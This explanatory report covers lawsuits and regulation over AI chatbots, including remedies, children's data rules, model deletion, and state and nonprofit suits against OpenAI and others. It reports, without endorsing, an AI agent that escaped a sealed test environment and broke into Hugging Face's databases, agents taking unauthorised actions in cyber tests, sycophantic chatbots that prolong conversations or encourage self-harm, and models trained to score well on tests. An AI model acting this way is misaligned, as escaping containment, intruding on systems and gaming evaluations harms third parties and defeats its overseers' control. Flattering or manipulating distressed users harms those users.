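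OpenAI could also argue that its parental controls, alerts and age prediction already provide much of what the Raines want. The Raines could respond by citing the failures that the Youth AI Safety Institute found. They would then be disputing how well these product fixes work, which the judge could resolve without examining the model's training.

### Which earlier remedies lasted

Chapman and colleagues, from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Tech Justice Law and the University of Southern California's Neely Center, propose a more ambitious set of remedies for future cases. They reviewed nearly 100 earlier remedies, including privacy orders by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and settlements over tobacco, opioids and police misconduct. They then discussed a draft with more than 60 litigators, state officials and researchers. Four of the eight authors work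 at Tech Justice Law, which represents families suing chatbot companies, so the framework partly reflects what plaintiffs want.

Their main conclusion is that damages alone rarely produce lasting change, because a rich company can absorb them. The clearest success they describe is public access to documents. Minnesota's 1998 settlement with tobacco companies created an archive of internal records, and a nationwide settlement that year expanded the disclosures. The University of California, San Francisco, now hosts the documents, and researchers have used its industry archives in hundreds of publications. Settlements with opioid companies and the e-cigarette maker JUUL also required archives. A similar archive could keep OpenAI's test results available after a case ended, though it would have to exclude privileged material and protect trade secrets and users' privacy.

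Other common remedies have done less well. Chapman and colleagues reject staff training as a main remedy because it hasn't been shown to improve design. They also reject remedies that depend on users' consent, since people stop reading repeated prompts. Compliance reports can become formulaic, and independent monitors of police departments have had uneven results. For many of the review's own proposals, Chapman and colleagues show that a court or company has agreed to something similar, but not how well it worked.

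For chatbots, they propose banning replies that use emotional manipulation to prolong a conversation. They also want courts to target designs that mimic humans and increase sycophancy, even if training produced the sycophancy unintentionally. Minors would get a version without humanlike features by default. These changes could require retraining the model as well as rewriting its system prompt.

Several proposals concern testing and related decisions. An independent monitor could inspect internal records, interview employees and commission audits of test results on a schedule tied to the company's product releases. The company would have to keep the tests that support its safety claims and, where relevant, its reasons for rejecting safer designs. It would also have to stop rewarding staff for meeting goals linked to the harm, just as several opioid manufacturers agreed to stop rewarding sales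 volume. If a chatbot team earns bonuses for increasing use, changing those bonuses might affect which model it releases.

They also want companies to exempt a group of users from design changes for at least a year, so that researchers can compare them with everyone else. This could reveal slow effects, such as growing dependence, that short trials miss. It works less well when the change improves safety. For example, keeping thousands of people on GPT-4o after releasing a safer model would have been hard to defend.

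### Meta's settlement with the states

Meta's settlement over teenagers has several of these features. The states alleged that Meta had designed Instagram and Facebook to drive compulsive use and had misled families about the risks, according to the California Attorney General. In August 2026, eight days after a federal trial began, Meta agreed to change its apps and pay about $18 billion, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). PPC Land (2026) reported that the company admitted nothing and that the federal court entered the judgment on 26 August.

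Teenagers will generally be limited to a combined two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, with no access between midnight and 6 a.m., according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta must also strengthen age checks and parental controls, limit notifications, hide like counts by default and offer a feed that isn't personalised. Most of the terms last ten years. Meta (2026) presented them as a new industry standard and urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures.

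Nearly all of these are product fixes. The non-personalised feed comes closest to changing Meta's algorithms, but it is optional for teenagers, and Meta can keep improving the personalised version. EPIC, a privacy group, said more was needed to address the company's underlying data practices.

An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal communications as needed to check whether the company is following the settlement, according to Tech Policy Press. The auditor will report to a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices and publish summaries. The courts can enforce or modify the terms, but JURIST notes that private individuals gain no new right to enforce them.

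A similar settlement with OpenAI could give outsiders extensive access but little information about training. If the company promised only age checks and time limits, an auditor would need records about those, and would have no reason to read reward designs or test results unless the states also included terms on training or testing.

### Could a judge supervise training?

An injunction has to be clear enough for a judge to decide whether the company disobeyed it. An order not to train a sycophantic model would be too vague, because a chatbot should agree with users who are right, and the order doesn't define when agreement becomes sycophancy.

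A judge could instead forbid a specific method, such as rewarding a model for users' thumbs-up clicks. An auditor could check compliance fairly easily from training records. But the April 2025 update went wrong because several changes combined, and a company could obey the order while getting a similar effect from another signal.

The order could limit how often a model gives poor replies and let the company decide how to meet that limit. Suppose a judge required that no more than 5% of a model's replies in simulated crisis conversations be poor. If the model's true rate were exactly 5%, a test of 1,000 independent replies would usually give a rate between about 3.6% and 6.4%. A test of 10,000 would narrow that range to about 4.6% to 5.4%. The order would therefore need to specify a sample size and a margin of error. It would also need an agreed definition of a poor reply, on which even OpenAI's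 clinicians often differed.

The company could also train its model specifically to score well on the test, which may be partly why OpenAI's automated scores rose more than its clinicians' ratings in October 2025. An auditor could reduce this problem by keeping the test conversations secret and replacing them regularly, but that would cost more.

There is some precedent for supervising an algorithm by its results. Chapman and colleagues note that in an earlier housing discrimination settlement, Meta agreed to change its advertising algorithms and have a third party assess how fairly they delivered ads. Fairness was easier to measure there because an assessor could compare the people eligible to see an ad with the people who saw it, whereas emotional support has no comparable benchmark.

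Orders about process are easier to supervise. A judge could require OpenAI to test long conversations before each release, keep the results, and have a named executive explain in writing any decision to launch despite a decline in the results. The FTC's order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid requires annual testing of biometric systems for accuracy and demographic bias. An independent expert can check the work, so the judge needn't understand reward models. Such an order would also raise fewer free-speech problems than one dictating a chatbot's replies. But a company could run every required test, explain its decision in writing, and still release a bad model.

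The order would also have to cover future models. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 a month after GPT-5.1, so an order that named one model could be out of date before the first audit. Chapman and colleagues think attorneys general and regulators are better placed than private plaintiffs to enforce measurement requirements, because the work takes years of oversight. A family that has finished its case doesn't have staff to review new test reports every few months.

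## Children's conversations as training data

Megan Garcia's request to have models deleted, which no judge ruled on, depended on how Character Technologies had obtained its training data. Training is more directly at issue under data law than under product liability law. A family suing over a defective design may be able to win by showing how the chatbot behaved. But a regulator who suspects a company of training on data it had no right to use has to find out what went into the model and whose consent the company had, and then decide whether the company may keep the model.

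### The under-13 rule

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), the main US law on children's data, generally requires an online service to get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. The law covers services directed at children, and general services whose operators actually know a particular user is under 13. Parents can have the information deleted, but they can't sue under COPPA, which only the FTC and other public authorities enforce.

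The FTC amended its COPPA rule in 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. A company now needs a parent's separate consent to share a child's information with third parties, unless the service can't work without sharing it. When the FTC published the rule, it said that sharing information to train AI doesn't qualify for this exception. A company that trains its own model on chats it collected doesn't need the separate consent, but it still needs a parent's consent to collect the chats. Companies also can't keep children's information indefinitely.

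COPPA's age limit matters more than any of these details, because the law covers only children under 13. Sewell Setzer was 14 and Adam Raine was 16, so it protected neither of them. ChatGPT's minimum age is 13, and if a 12-year-old lies about her age, OpenAI may not have the "actual knowledge" the law requires. OpenAI's age prediction weakens that defence only slightly, because it separates minors from adults but doesn't identify who is under 13.

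### How a regulator takes a model away

Disgorgement usually means giving up the profits of wrongdoing, but in algorithmic disgorgement a company gives up a model. The FTC first ordered it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy accused of deceptively collecting Facebook users' data (Lee, 2025, *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*). By March 2025 the FTC had used the remedy in at least nine more settlements.

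The precedent on children's data is a 2022 settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The app collected details such as weight and food intake. The government alleged that the sign-up process encouraged younger children to claim they were at least 13. Hundreds of users later changed their birth dates to show that they were under 13, and the app let them carry on. WW paid $1.5 million and agreed to an order that worked roughly as follows:

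1. The government identified the unlawful collection, which was the gathering of under-13s' information without proper notice to parents and their consent.
2. WW had to delete that information.
3. It had to work out which models or algorithms it had developed with the information, even in part.
4. It had to destroy them and confirm to the FTC that it had done so.

Step 3 is the most severe because "in part", read literally, means that one child's records could require the destruction of a whole model. That may be tolerable for a diet app, whose algorithms are probably cheap to rebuild, but a frontier developer would argue that it is far out of proportion for a model trained on trillions of words. The FTC doesn't appear to have ordered a frontier developer to destroy a general-purpose model, so nobody knows how a court would respond.

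The FTC's 2023 case against Amazon involved Alexa, a product closer to a chatbot. The government alleged that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings for years and used them to improve its speech recognition. Amazon paid $25 million and accepted limits on using recordings that people had asked it to delete. Such limits restrict only future training, which is much less disruptive for a company than having to delete a model.

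### The claims over ChatGPT

A parent of two children in Hawaii filed a proposed class action against OpenAI in federal court in California on 13 October 2026. The children, aged 12 and 16, both began using ChatGPT that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026). The complaint alleges that ChatGPT draws out health information, family details, photos and voice recordings, and that OpenAI builds a profile of each child. It also alleges that OpenAI trained its language models on data from millions of young users without valid consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*.

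The plaintiffs rely on contract law, which avoids COPPA's age limit. They say OpenAI's terms of use are void for minors under California law, so OpenAI can't treat a child's click on "Continue" as permission. If they are right, the argument covers the 16-year-old as well as the 12-year-old. OpenAI could reply that minors can usually cancel their contracts, but that not all of those contracts are void from the start. No court has ruled on this.

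The plaintiffs want a declaration, restitution and an equity stake in OpenAI. They request the stake on the theory that the children's data helped create the company's value, so the children should own some of it. Bot Mutiny doesn't list the deletion of a model among the requests, so the plaintiffs could win without OpenAI having to change any model. They would still need evidence of what OpenAI trained on to show how much it gained from the children's data.

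OpenAI had not responded to the suit when Bot Mutiny covered it. OpenAI's parental controls let a parent with a linked account stop the company from training on their teenager's chats, but this doesn't affect models the company has already trained.

The eight states that announced suits the next day also accuse OpenAI of using children's data without proper consent and of doing too little to identify which users are children. Bernard and Hendrix call this secondary to the states' claim that OpenAI misled people about safety. Montana, for example, bases part of its case on state privacy law. Such laws can protect teenagers whom COPPA leaves out, and an attorney general can investigate without first finding a family willing to sue. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, OpenAI responded that no system is perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers. OpenAI mostly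 discussed safety features and said little about consent to training.

### The auction of Character.AI's chats

Character Technologies' bankruptcy raised the question of who else might get to train on children's conversations. On 14 October, two days after the bankruptcy filing, state officials first raised privacy concerns about a sale, in *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026). On 24 November the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject the planned auction.

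The sale would have included chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). The attorneys general said each chat was linked to a user's profile, and that the data included risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. Some users had confided in Characters posing as therapists or doctors. The only bidder the company had disclosed was set up a day before it was selected, according to Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026).

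The attorneys general relied on a privacy policy that told users the company did not sell personal information. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, the policy also warned that chat histories and voice recordings could pass to a new owner if the business changed hands, which gave the company a partial answer. Under bankruptcy law, if a company's policy forbids transferring personal information, the court generally has to hear from a privacy ombudsman and consider whether the sale would break other laws.

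Congress added that rule after a dispute over Toysmart, an online toy shop that tried to sell its customer list in 2000 despite promising never to share it. The FTC sued the shop and also accused it of violating COPPA. A Disney subsidiary eventually paid to have the list destroyed.

AI developers are willing to pay for a bankrupt company's records. PPC Land's *Google wins bankrupt Spirit Airlines data for 10 million* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Spirit chose Google's $10 million bid for its corporate data, with identifying details removed. The runner-up was Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers. A companion chatbot developer would plausibly value years of intimate role-play more than an airline's files, but this doesn't show that Character.AI's bidders wanted the chats for training.

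The auction ended in early December with a winning bid of over $32 million, which still needs court approval. Character.AI said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the service would keep running and that user data would move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

Excluding minors' chats from the sale looks like a real concession to the attorneys general, but the company can exclude only the chats of minors it knows about. A 14-year-old who registered as an adult may have her chats transferred with the adults'. And if the company trained any of the models in the sale on minors' chats, leaving out the chats won't remove what the models learned from them. Barring the buyer from training on old conversations would protect adults too, but it wouldn't remove what the models had already learned either.

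### What Italy's regulator learned about Replika

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people of every age and requires a company to have a legal basis for each use of their data, including training. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national authorities, said in December 2024 that an authority could order a company to erase an unlawfully trained model.

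Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has gone furthest in acting against companion chatbots. It blocked Replika, an app offering a virtual friend, therapist or romantic partner, in February 2023 and fined its US maker, Luka, €5 million in April 2025. According to *AI*, the Garante's press release announcing the fine, Luka had not identified a legal basis for its data processing when the app was blocked, and it had no age checks even though it claimed to exclude minors.

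The full decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), is an unusually specific public account of how a companion chatbot learns from its users. Luka told the authority that it fine-tuned its model on three kinds of data:

- reactions to individual messages, which users could mark as "like", "dislike", "love", "funny", "meaningless" or "offensive"
- ratings of whole conversations as "happy", "neutral" or "sad"
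- snippets of conversation that gave context for the reactions and ratings

These are approval signals, much like the thumbs-up clicks that contributed to OpenAI's sycophancy problem in April 2025. Luka's letter doesn't show how much weight each signal had, or that the training made Replika harmful. A regulator got this information by sending Luka a list of questions, which it answered about a month later, while the families in the OpenAI cases are still trying to get comparable records through discovery.

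Luka relied on "legitimate interest" for this training, a legal basis that doesn't require users' consent. It also argued that it used no personal data, because it removed names and other identifiers and shuffled the snippets. That argument is open to doubt, since a snippet about an unusual illness or family can identify someone without a name. The Garante left the question for a separate inquiry into the data Luka used throughout the model's life, including its training. It asked Luka for its risk assessments and for details of the types of data it had used and any steps it had taken to make the data anonymous.

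That inquiry had no published result as of early December 2026, more than 18 months after it opened. Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull’attività 2025* (2026), the authority's July press summary of its 2025 work, doesn't report one. The notice on the decision says Luka's challenge to the fine was pending.

The Garante's later case against Character.AI focused more on the product. In July 2026 it fined Character Technologies €158,000 and ordered better age checks, a working delay before a blocked child can try to register again, and private settings by default for minors, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*. The violations listed in Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* don't include a breach of Article 6 of the GDPR, which requires a legal basis for using data, so the fine doesn't seem to rest on how the company trained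 its models.

In 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. According to *Establish, Then Escape?*, the Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, ruling that Italy lost authority over the case once regulators recognised OpenAI's Irish establishment. Luka told the Garante in 2023 that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands, so it may try a similar argument.

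Regulators have had more success with informal pressure. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI gave users a way to opt out of training. Ireland's regulator persuaded Meta to pause training on Europeans' public posts for almost a year. It also took X to court, and X agreed to stop using certain European posts to train its Grok chatbot. These interventions changed what companies could train on but did not address how a model treats a distressed user.

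### What deletion can and can't remove

Removing a conversation's influence from a model is hard, unlike deleting the conversation from a database. Training on a conversation slightly changes a huge number of weights, and later training changes the same weights again, so no separate part of the model holds that influence and could be deleted. The reliable method is to retrain the model without the conversation.

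Researchers have proposed splitting the training data so that removing a conversation takes less retraining. Suppose a developer divides its data at random into 20 parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers. Removing one conversation then means retraining one model out of 20. But removing 50 conversations would mean retraining about 18 models on average (20 × (1 − 0.95^50)), and removing chats from two million children would mean retraining all of them. Large chatbots aren't normally built this way.

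Other methods train the finished model further to suppress what it learned from particular data. They need less computing power, but later training can bring the suppressed material back. A regulator would also struggle to check the result, because tests of whether a model was trained on a given text are often unreliable.

The problem is easier to fix if the company used children's chats only in post-training. It could return to a version of the model saved before that stage and repeat the later steps without the chats, which costs far less than starting again. To do this, the company must have kept the earlier version and a record of which data it used when. If developers trained a new model on the outputs of one trained on children's chats, a court would have to decide whether the new model was also developed "in part" from the children's data, even though the chats themselves were not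 in its training data.

Lee argues that destroying a shared model can burden people who did nothing wrong, because many unrelated companies may run products on it, while sometimes barely affecting the wrongdoer. Deleting a frontier model because of how its developer treated teenagers could disable a hospital's software. If the developer had already retired the model, as OpenAI has retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it would lose almost nothing, and the deletion could destroy evidence that the families need.

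Lee distinguishes deleting a model because of how a company obtained its data from deleting it because of the harm it does in use. Regulators and litigants have started to consider deletion for harm, which resembles a product recall. It fits the complaints about GPT-4o better, since the families mostly object to how the model behaved. But it lacks the main advantage of data law, because the regulator would again have to prove that the model was harmful and that the harm justified removing it.

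Training on lawfully obtained data can cause the same harm. If OpenAI removed every child's conversation from its training data, adults' ratings could still train the model to flatter. Even if Luka got clear consent from every adult user, it could still train Replika on which messages they marked "love".

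## State enforcement and the suit to halt frontier development

A company that trains a chatbot to flatter people may break consumer protection law even if it collected the training data lawfully. Every US state bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the FTC enforces a similar federal ban. These bans are broad enough to cover how a company designs, tests and advertises a chatbot, and the officials who enforce them have powers that families lack.

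### What a state can do that a family can't

An attorney general can usually demand documents and sworn answers before suing. A family has to sue first, and the company can then delay much of the exchange of evidence by asking the judge to dismiss the case. A company can also challenge an attorney general's demand in court, but it can't end a state's investigation by settling with one family.

States also have less to prove about causation. To show deception, a state generally needs evidence that a company's claims were likely to mislead consumers. It doesn't have to show that a particular training choice led to a particular death, and OpenAI's defence in the Raine case is strongest on causation.

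A judge can also impose civil penalties, which don't depend on anyone's losses. Their size depends heavily on how the judge counts violations. Florida law allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Florida alleges in its June 2026 complaint against OpenAI that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in the state are under 13. The maximum penalty would be $200 million if a judge counted 20,000 of those users' accounts as separate violations, but $10,000 if the judge counted one misleading advertising campaign as a single violation. Even $200 million is about 0.02% of the $850 billion valuation that Florida cites for OpenAI, so an order to change the company's conduct would probably matter more than the money.

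Such an order can cover testing. Kelley Drye's *State AGs, and Mark Twain, Hold Companies Accountable for AI Use* describes Massachusetts's settlement with Earnest, a student lender it accused of failing to guard against unequal outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants, partly in its automated lending decisions. Earnest had to set up a system for testing and assessing its AI models. Massachusetts relied on general consumer protection and lending law rather than a law specific to AI.

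Deception claims have a weakness, though, because a company can close the gap between what it says and what is true by changing only what it says. OpenAI could stop describing ChatGPT as safe for teenagers without changing the model. But a state trying to prove that the description was false would want to see the results of OpenAI's own tests.

### Questions about testing before any state sued OpenAI

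In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they run chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they measure, test and monitor for harm before and after release, especially harm to children. It also asked how they make money from users' engagement and how they develop and approve characters.

The FTC issued its chatbot orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Companies have to answer, but the FTC can't publish their trade secrets, and the public usually sees only a summary report, which can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. It doesn't appear to have published any findings from the chatbot orders yet.

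State attorneys general began asking about testing around the same time. According to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025), 44 of them warned AI companies in August 2025 to stop hurting children through what their chatbots said, after reports of sexual conversations between chatbots and minors.

Their next letter, in December, was about how companies make and check the models. The attorneys general wanted "more quality control" over chatbots, according to Iowa's announcement, carried in the River Cities' Reader (2025). They asked companies to test models for sycophantic and delusional answers before release, and to let independent auditors examine unreleased models and publish their findings. The Iowa Attorney General listed signatories from 42 states and territories, including Florida and five of the eight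 states that announced suits against OpenAI the following October.

The letter asked for more scrutiny of testing than either the Raines or Garcia had sought in court, though it was not binding.

By mid-May 2026, the Iowa Attorney General's office was recommending an outside law firm for an investigation of OpenAI and expected to need sworn testimony and expert witnesses. On 12 June, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026).

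### Florida sues first

Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June. The state accuses them of suppressing internal safety warnings and marketing ChatGPT to children, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The claims include four counts of deceptive and unfair trade practices and two each of negligence and product liability, Quartz (2026) reports, citing NBC News. Florida also calls ChatGPT a public nuisance. In *Florida Is Suing Sam Altman and OpenAI Over Public Safety Risks*, Small (2026) reports that the state sought civil penalties and an order restricting OpenAI's collection of children's data.

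Florida's lawyers describe ChatGPT's training mainly to show that the chatbot imitates people and learns from their conversations. They also argue that a Florida court has jurisdiction over OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, partly because the foundation publishes the Model Spec, which contains the training rules.

The attorney general's office had investigated OpenAI before suing, but its opening allegations rely largely on advertisements, press reports and outside studies. In the complaint, the office vouches directly only for its allegations about the defendants' public statements and makes all others "upon information and belief". So in June there was little sign that Florida had obtained internal evidence about training or testing through its power to demand documents.

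The case spent part of the summer in federal court before a federal judge sent it back to the state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida had said in its complaint that it was making no federal claims, which made it harder to argue that the case belonged in federal court.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* reports that the agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The agent found a software flaw, got out of a test environment that was supposed to be sealed and offline, and broke into the databases of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

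Fifteen states, led by Iowa, wrote to Altman in early August. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the other signatories say OpenAI never confirmed that the environment was isolated. They object that OpenAI ran the agent without the classifiers, or filters, that normally block dangerous hacking. They told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop such tests until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama issued a subpoena later that month, according to its Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

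In the chatbot cases, plaintiffs say OpenAI tested GPT-4o too little before releasing it. The states now had nearly the opposite worry, because in the Hugging Face case the test itself caused the damage. A developer can't find out how well a model can hack without letting it try, and a test with the filters on would partly measure the filters. OpenAI could therefore defend switching the filters off, but it's much harder to defend doing so without checking that the agent couldn't reach the internet. If a judge banned these tests outright, OpenAI might learn what a model could do only after releasing it, which would work against what the attorneys general had asked for in December.

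Meta and Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. Both disclosed that their systems had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests, CNN (2026) reported.

### From children's data to new models

On 28 September Florida asked a state court for a temporary injunction against developing new models without independent safety guardrails, as Stan reported in *Stop calling it safe* (2026). It also asked the judge to bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT, restrict the chatbot's humanlike manner, including its use of the first person, and stop it from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. Most of the requests about children and conversation fit the case Florida filed in June. The request about new models depends heavily on the agent incidents, including the Hugging Face incident, an attack on the RubyGems coding service and attempts to hack US government websites.

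Florida's lawyers argue that OpenAI's leaders have publicly asked for this kind of restraint: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." This is a weak legal argument, because a chief executive can sensibly want a rule that slows every competitor and still oppose an order that slows only his company.

In June, Florida asked the judge to stop unlawful practices "in the State of Florida". A Florida judge can fairly easily order OpenAI not to offer a product to Floridians, but stopping engineers in California from training a model would affect users everywhere. The state would also need to explain why a narrower order couldn't protect its residents.

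OpenAI paused training its most capable models the week before Florida filed its motion, according to *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* (Downing, 2026). *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Reuters, puts the pause after the filing. Downing wrote two days after the motion, so the earlier date seems more likely, and the motion probably didn't cause the pause. OpenAI said it would not resume training until it had added safeguards. The motion was still pending in mid-November. Florida's investigation also covers possible criminal charges, according to *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026).

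The FTC, too, moved from studying the industry to investigating possible violations. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, formal requests for evidence that can precede a lawsuit (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*, 2026). The FTC also plans to make top executives testify. Its 2025 orders were mainly about children. Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026) links the new investigation to AI security incidents that the public hadn't known about.

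### Eight suits on one day

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October. The states share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, according to Bernard and Hendrix. Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach compared the coordination to the states' opioid litigation, Opsahl reported in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (2026).

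The states' main claim is that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was harmful. They allege that it encouraged suicide, violence and delusions, and gave dangerous medical advice. Iowa also accuses OpenAI of failing to give proper warnings or restrict how minors use the chatbot. Iowa's case relies partly on the private suits over teenagers' deaths.

To support this claim, the states allege that OpenAI moved from one release to the next with too little safety testing, despite warnings from whistleblowers. They describe sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as ways to make users dependent. They also say OpenAI broke a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research.

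A deception claim based on the broken pledge could let a state examine model development unusually directly. To prove the claim, the state would need records of how OpenAI divided its computing power between safety research and everything else, which a family doesn't need to show that a chatbot gave bad advice. OpenAI could respond that consumers don't choose a chatbot because of the company's research budget, or that the pledge described a plan and wasn't a promise to customers. A judge might accept either argument and still let the rest of the case continue.

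All eight states also raise concerns about agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' wishes, and they cite OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face. Iowa goes further and makes OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents a separate count, so a judge could reject its argument about children and ChatGPT and still have to decide whether the agent tests were unlawful.

However, Iowa's count may be harder to win than its claims about children. Consumer protection law applies more readily to a parent who relied on an age rating than to a company whose servers an agent attacked. Iowa would have to connect the tests to consumers, perhaps by showing that OpenAI misled them about its control over its agents or put their personal data at risk. In August, the 15 states had similarly written that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI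 to preserve materials* (2026), but this was not a finding that it had.

OpenAI responded to the eight suits by saying that no system is perfect and that it protects teenagers. This addresses the claims about children more than those about agents or rushed testing. At the Iowa Capitol, Attorney General Brenna Bird quoted a recent interview in which Altman said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for the technology's benefits. The quotation is useful to Bird politically, but accepting that a technology carries risks is different from lying about them.

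Nine state cases, including Florida's, were now under way. California's attorney general brought a tenth in November, calling OpenAI a public nuisance, KSBY reported. A loss in one state wouldn't bind the others, but a strict order in any of them might lead OpenAI to change a model for everyone, because maintaining a separate version for one state would be expensive.

### The suit to stop new models

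On 12 November four nonprofit groups asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, a consumer group; Heat Initiative, a child-safety group; the Irreplaceable Education Fund; and the Alliance for Secure AI.

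The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens its argument with the July break-in, which the plaintiffs say involved hundreds of agents and went unnoticed at OpenAI for days. It then lists other incidents, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. This opening section says little about children.

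They sue under California's unfair competition law, which bans "unlawful" business practices. To use that part of the law, a plaintiff normally has to identify some other law that the practice breaks. Bot Mutiny lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves over and over
- building AI that matches human intelligence across the board, or superintelligence, which exceeds it
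- releasing powerful models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to control

The claim about hacking is the easiest to connect to existing law, since unauthorised access to computers is illegal. No general law bans developing superintelligence, so for their broader claims the plaintiffs need to argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares. They say the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computer systems.

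California courts have been fairly open to nuisance claims about products. In 2017 a state appeal court largely upheld an order making former lead paint manufacturers pay to clean up older homes. Oklahoma's highest court took a narrower view in 2021, when it threw out a nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. But both cases concerned harm that had already happened, and most of the harm the nonprofits want to prevent has not happened yet.

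The plaintiffs quote the defendants as evidence of the danger. Anthropic's Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. In a November filing for its planned share offering, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These statements are awkward for companies that must argue the danger is speculative, but they don't show which model would cause a disaster, or how. Judges usually want evidence that harm is likely before they stop a business, and a one-in-four chance may not meet that standard. The plaintiffs can answer that the standard makes little sense when the possible harm includes everyone's death.

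To have standing, the nonprofits, like the Raines, must show that they lost money or property because of the practice. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from the companies' models. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted a similar theory from a doctors' group that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The nonprofits can't count the cost of the lawsuit itself, and they will need to tie their other spending to each defendant. They can still show a financial loss more easily than a bereaved family, whose loss isn't mainly financial.

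California judges can refuse an injunction under this law if granting it would draw them into complex policy that belongs with legislators or regulators. A request to stop five companies from building more capable AI looks like a strong candidate for refusal on that ground. The court would have to define a "new model", decide when development had become safe enough to resume, and supervise extremely complicated engineering. The plaintiffs' best answer is that Congress hasn't regulated the technology, so no regulator is available to do this instead. A judge could also avoid most of the difficulty with a narrower order, such as one requiring independent checks on the containment of agents before each test.

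**Speech.** OpenAI has already raised the First Amendment in the Florida State University shooting case, and the widow of one victim says it can't protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The companies could argue that stopping a new chatbot before release would block lawful speech along with harmful speech. That objection is serious for an order against all new models but much weaker for an order against breaking into computers, which is the narrowest part of the suit and again the strongest.

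A freeze could also harm some of the people in the earlier chatbot cases. OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 to respond better to people in distress. If an order treated a retrained model as a new one, it could block improvements like that while leaving existing chatbots in use. An exception for safety updates would help, but the court would have to decide which updates improve safety. Developers themselves can misjudge this, as OpenAI did with its April 2025 update.

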